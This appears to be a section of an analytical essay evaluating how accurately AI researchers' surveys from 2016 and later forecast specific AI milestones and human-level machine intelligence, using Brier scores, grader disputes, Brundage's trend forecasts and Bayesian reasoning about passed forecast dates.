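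Levermore also tested whether the respondents' dates were generally too early or too late. The actual forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. Making every date 1.5 times further away gave 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his post), and making every date sooner by the same factor gave 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. He concluded that the respondents had the pace about right. Applying his stated rounding rule to his published medians reproduces the 0.21, but with a factor of 1.5 it gives only about 0.24 for later dates and 0.25 for sooner ones. The actual forecasts still score best, but by a smaller margin.

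He warned that he could count only what laboratories had made public, so he may have missed some achievements. He also said that his judgements were partly subjective and that he had written the post quickly. He thought that rounding had unfairly penalised the respondents by treating a probability of 25% or 40% as 10%, but it made little difference overall. Joining the three dates with straight lines and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of about 0.22. This reduces the penalty for the surprises but increases it for failures such as the game Angry Birds.

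### What would a guesser have scored?

A commenter on the post objected that random guessing scores 0.25, so the respondents had done only slightly better than chance, and Levermore's shifted versions had done worse. Levermore replied that the score for random guessing depends on what "random" means. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, but choosing 0% or 100% by coin toss scores 0.5 on average, and picking any number from 0% to 100% at random scores 0.33. Choosing randomly among 10%, 50% and 90%, the only values in his scoring, gives 0.36. The commenter accepted the correction.

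Levermore's arithmetic is right, but these guessers are a weak comparison. A fairer comparison is with someone who, like the rain forecaster, knows roughly how fast AI is moving but not which milestones will come sooner. The respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, to be reached. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, practically the same as the respondents. The respondents' skill was in judging the overall pace, and their opinions about which milestones would come first hardly improved their score.

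Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones and got a score of 0.31, which he took as a slight sign that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he reported only one shuffle, and under his rounding rule the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Shuffled forecasts are also easier to beat than a flat 28% forecast, because they include confident probabilities assigned to the wrong tasks.

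### Ten milestones and their outcomes

Levermore's method relies on one of the two framings, while the dates that Grace and colleagues published combine both. The table below gives those dates for ten of the milestones. It also gives AI Impacts' figures for the median chance that people in the percentages framing assigned to each milestone within ten years, a period that ended in May and June 2026.

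| Milestone | Years to 50% in 2016 | 50% date | Chance within 10 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 3 | mid-2019 | 90% | Late: not reached by 2023 |
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | early 2020 | 70% | Reached in 2019 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | early 2022 | 55% | Late: not reached by 2023 |
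| StarCraft 2, against the best players | 6 | mid-2022 | 70% | Disputed |
| School history essay with a high grade | 9.6 | early 2026 | 25% | Reached in 2023, with some dispute |
| 5 km city race against the fastest runners | 11.8 | spring 2028 | 30% | Date not yet due |
| Go, with no more practice games than a human | 17.6 | early 2034 | 10% | Date not yet due |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | mid-2049 | 1% | Date not yet due |
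| Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | spring 2050 | 5% | Reached by 2025 |
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 43.4 | late 2059 | 5% | Disputed |

Progress in robots and game programs since 2023 doesn't change the "late" entries, because their 50% dates had already passed when the graders checked. The dates marked "not yet due" could still prove too far in the future, for example if a robot wins the 5 km race before 2028.

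The 2016 respondents forecast that AI would need another 17.6 years to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol weeks before the survey, but according to the question's text, it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. The forecast is therefore not an example of experts missing an event that had already happened.

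### The judgements in dispute

Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and reached similar conclusions. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, and found the respondents' accuracy "mind-boggling". His main example was the school essay, which respondents who answered in years had predicted for 2023, the year he judged that AI had managed it. But the combined forecast from both framings was early 2026, and respondents who answered in percentages gave AI only a 25% chance of managing it by mid-2026, so the apparent precision depends partly on which group is used.

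Levermore had not counted the essay milestone as reached in February 2023. He found a teacher who had rated two of ChatGPT's history essays below average, and reasoned that a clear success would have attracted more publicity. When readers pointed him to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, he agreed that it met the standard, but it had come out after his cut-off. Counting the essay as reached would raise his Brier score to about 0.24.

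The dispute over StarCraft is partly about the phrase "the best human players". DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professionals, but Levermore took the phrase to mean the very best player, against whom AlphaStar's record was weaker. AlphaStar also didn't play from video of the screen, which the milestone required. But one reader argued that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a lab could have lifted the limit and added a program to read the screen. If so, the milestone was feasible before its forecast date.

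The same question arises for Angry Birds, which respondents had thought the easiest of all 32. Levermore attributed the failure to a lack of serious attempts by leading laboratories. The survey had told respondents to ignore whether laboratories would choose to do a task, but the graders needed a public result. Respondents may therefore have been right about what was feasible and still been marked wrong. AI Impacts' *Atari early* makes a similar argument about outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games, which Levermore also marked as unmet. It concludes that a well-resourced laboratory could probably do so within a year, even before 2021, the year by which the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance.

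The Python sorting milestone specified that the system would receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. One grader doubted that language models qualified, because they learn from public code that includes the algorithm they are asked to write. Levermore replied that the condition covered what the system receives when it does the task, not what it learned in training. Alexander's own grades are inconsistent, since his article lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as reached in one table and as unreached in two others.

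The poker milestone is relatively clear. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat human professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges in Alexander's account accepted this as meeting the milestone.

### Language, mathematics, games and robots

Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the respondents expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The combined 2016 dates allow a rough check. Levermore counted ten milestones reached by the spring of 2023, and the school essay makes 11. For nine of them, the combined 50% date was still at least a few months away. Seven of those nine involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining game moves, writing the essay and answering three kinds of question. The other two involve images. Only three milestones were clearly overdue: Angry Birds, StarCraft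 and laundry.

The evidence that experts underestimated progress on language is therefore fairly good, though not uniform. In early 2023 neither grader thought AI could translate as well as an amateur, handle telephone banking or read text aloud like a voice actor. Respondents had predicted that these three would take between 8 and 9 years, so they weren't overdue, but AI had not achieved them early, as it had the others.

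The respondents' largest known error is in mathematics. Their combined forecast for the Putnam milestone, which was to match the best human entrants, was 2050, about 25 years too late. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, a score very few people have ever matched. The model had far more computing time than a student has in the exam, but the milestone set no time limit.

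The theorem milestone is harder to grade. It requires a system to think of publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". AI systems have begun to produce original proofs, but graders could disagree for some time about whether they do so routinely or autonomously. The 2059 date still looks much too late, and researchers soon abandoned it. In the years framing, the 2016 respondents put the theorem milestone at 2066 and the Putnam milestone at 2051. By 2022, the medians in Alexander's table were 2037 and 2027.

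The evidence that experts were too optimistic about physical tasks is limited, because the list has only three such milestones: laundry, assembling any Lego set, and the 5 km race. Graders marked all three as unreached in 2023, but only laundry was overdue. The combined forecast date was late 2024 for Lego and 2028 for the race. The missed laundry date shows that experts underestimated the difficulty of folding clothes, but it is weak evidence about robots in general. The games are also doubtful evidence of slow progress, since laboratories may have lost interest in them.

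### The ten-year forecasts that have come due

The forecasts given as ten-year probabilities could be graded from mid-2026. The median probabilities for all 32 milestones add up to about 13, the number of milestones these respondents implicitly expected by then. Respondents who named years instead were much more optimistic. Joining their three median dates for each milestone with straight lines implies about 18 milestones by the same time. These totals are rough because each respondent saw only four milestones, so each median comes from a different small group.

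Adding the school essay and the Putnam competition to Levermore's ten milestones makes 12. Any two of the remaining language tasks would take the total past 13, and AI has made strong progress on such tasks since early 2023. So people who answered in percentages were probably too pessimistic overall, even though they were too confident about Angry Birds and laundry. To match the optimistic group, AI would have needed to reach six more milestones in about three years. That is possible, but finding out would require regrading the whole list.

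Such a regrading would also help to show which of the two framings gives better forecasts.

### Extrapolating a trend for one year

The 2016 respondents answered quickly and mostly from general impressions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made more systematic forecasts over shorter periods. In early 2016 he plotted the best scores that a single learning method had reached across several dozen Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional game tester. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data and forecast a median score of between about 190% and 250% by the end of the year.

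Brundage reported that two new DeepMind results fell near the bottom and the top of his range. In his later review, he put the best result of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if researchers tuned the settings separately for each game, so his earlier report looks a little generous.

Brundage published a list of forecasts for 2017, with a confidence level for each, and scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). Seven of the 11 forecasts he could mark came true, and his average confidence had been 70%, so he was only slightly overconfident. His Brier score was 0.22, which he called better than chance, "but barely". His calculation included a conditional forecast that he had said he would not count. Leaving it out gives 0.21, the same as Levermore's score for the 2016 respondents. The two scores aren't really comparable, since Brundage chose his own questions and admitted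 that one of his forecasts, that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017, was a "freebie".

Brundage based three of his forecasts on plotted trends in Atari scores. All three came true, with a Brier score of 0.12, compared with about 0.25 for the other eight. Two of his failures, on speech recognition and on the notoriously hard Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, came from trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He also expected a major advance in transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task to speed up another), largely because researchers were excited about it. He noted afterwards that researchers often get excited about a problem because it is hard.

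All four of his errors were overestimates of progress, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Several of his forecasts set only a minimum, such as beating 120% of a human score, so they could not have been counted as underestimates.

Two of the three successful Atari forecasts were settled by a median score of 434% from Ape-X, a system that used far more computing power and game experience than earlier ones. The best comparable result with ordinary resources was 223%, well below the forecast range of 300–500%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs who helped with the grading, said that all three forecasts would have failed if the systems had been compared at equal computing power. The trend had held because laboratories spent more. This doesn't make the extrapolation wrong, but anyone who projects a benchmark trend is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that spending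 will keep growing.

AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule, based on how often events had happened before, by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. The smaller margin on AI could be due to the subject, the choice of questions or the forecasters' knowledge.

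### The 10% dates that have passed

The forecasts of HLMI itself are much harder to assess. Müller and Bostrom's four groups and the 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by dates from 2020 to 2025, and all of those dates have passed without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, this is only weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic.

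Suppose we start out undecided between two possibilities. Either the experts were well calibrated, so that HLMI really had a 10% chance of arriving by their date, or they were hopelessly early and it had no chance at all. If they were calibrated, the probability of seeing no HLMI was 90%. If they were hopelessly early, it was 100%. Bayes' rule gives:

P(calibrated, given no HLMI) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.47

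Our belief that the experts were calibrated falls from 50% to 47%. No rival theory can lower it further, because none can give the absence of HLMI a probability above 100%. If the rival theory is instead that the experts were too pessimistic and the true chance of HLMI was 30%, the same evidence raises our belief in their calibration from 50% to 56%.

Five of the polls' 10% dates have passed without HLMI, but they are not separate tests, because they all concern the same event. If HLMI had come in 2020, it would have counted for every poll at once. Multiplying 0.9 by itself for each of the five dates, which gives 0.59, therefore overstates the evidence against the experts. A better method is to follow a single forecast curve for longer. Müller and Bostrom's combined medians, joined with straight lines, give HLMI about a 17% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. With that figure, our belief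 that the experts were well calibrated falls to 45% at the lowest.

The later dates will be far better tests. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the 50% date, which is 2040 for the combined 2012–2013 sample, the same calculation lowers our confidence in the forecasts from 50% to 33%. If it hasn't arrived by the 90% date, 2075, our confidence falls to 9%.

The 2025 date from the 2016 survey is an especially poor test of the typical respondent, because a minority who expected HLMI very soon made the aggregate date earlier than the simple median of 2031. Anyone who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2025 was badly wrong, but that is little evidence of how accurate the other respondents were.

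### Whether accuracy on milestones carries over

The dates that have already passed reveal little about whether to trust the HLMI forecasts. Levermore thought a good record on milestones was a slight reason to trust them, but warned that accuracy over a few years may not predict accuracy over decades. Respondents to the 2022 repeat of the survey forecast the same 32 tasks very badly, which gives more cause for doubt.

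Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the 2022 medians, and none that had come later or on time. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of reaching the milestone so soon. Some of the nine had already been reached before the survey. The median date for poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. That question may have been unfair, because people who see an achieved task on a list of future ones could assume that they have misunderstood it. But ChatGPT reached five other milestones within about three months of the survey, when the respondents' median forecasts for them had been 4 to 10 years. The tasks they expected soonest were only slightly more likely to be achieved first, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

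Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, regardless of the current year. They might say about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for moderately hard ones and about 50 for hard ones. This habit would have produced accurate forecasts for the moderately hard tasks in 2016, when they were six or seven years away, but forecasts that were years too late in 2022, when they were months away. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed, as it should without any news, and slipping by the full six years, as it would if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years.

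Only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the newer group may just have been worse at forecasting. But the two groups had similar qualifications, and it's hard to see why one would have had much more insight. If both groups were using the same habit, much of the 2016 score of 0.21 was due to luck. The HLMI forecasts could have come from the same habit, in which case even their later move to 2042, which Portfolio reports, may partly reflect a change in what sounded reasonable to respondents.

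Errors on individual tasks also matter differently for HLMI. Across a list of milestones, a forecast that is too late for essays and too early for laundry can still be about right on average. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If a researcher's forecast is 25 years too late for the Putnam competition and 25 years too early for a physical job that turns out to be the last task, the first error doesn't offset the second. Forecasting HLMI well therefore requires being right about the slowest tasks, and the milestone record so far consists mostly of quick ones.

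Respondents put only three milestones 30 or more years away: the bestseller, the Putnam competition and the publishable theorems. Most respondents also placed HLMI in that range. The Putnam forecast is the first of the three to be settled, and it was about 25 years too late. However, only ten years have passed, so a 30-year forecast can be settled by now only if it was much too late, and any that were about right or too early are still open.
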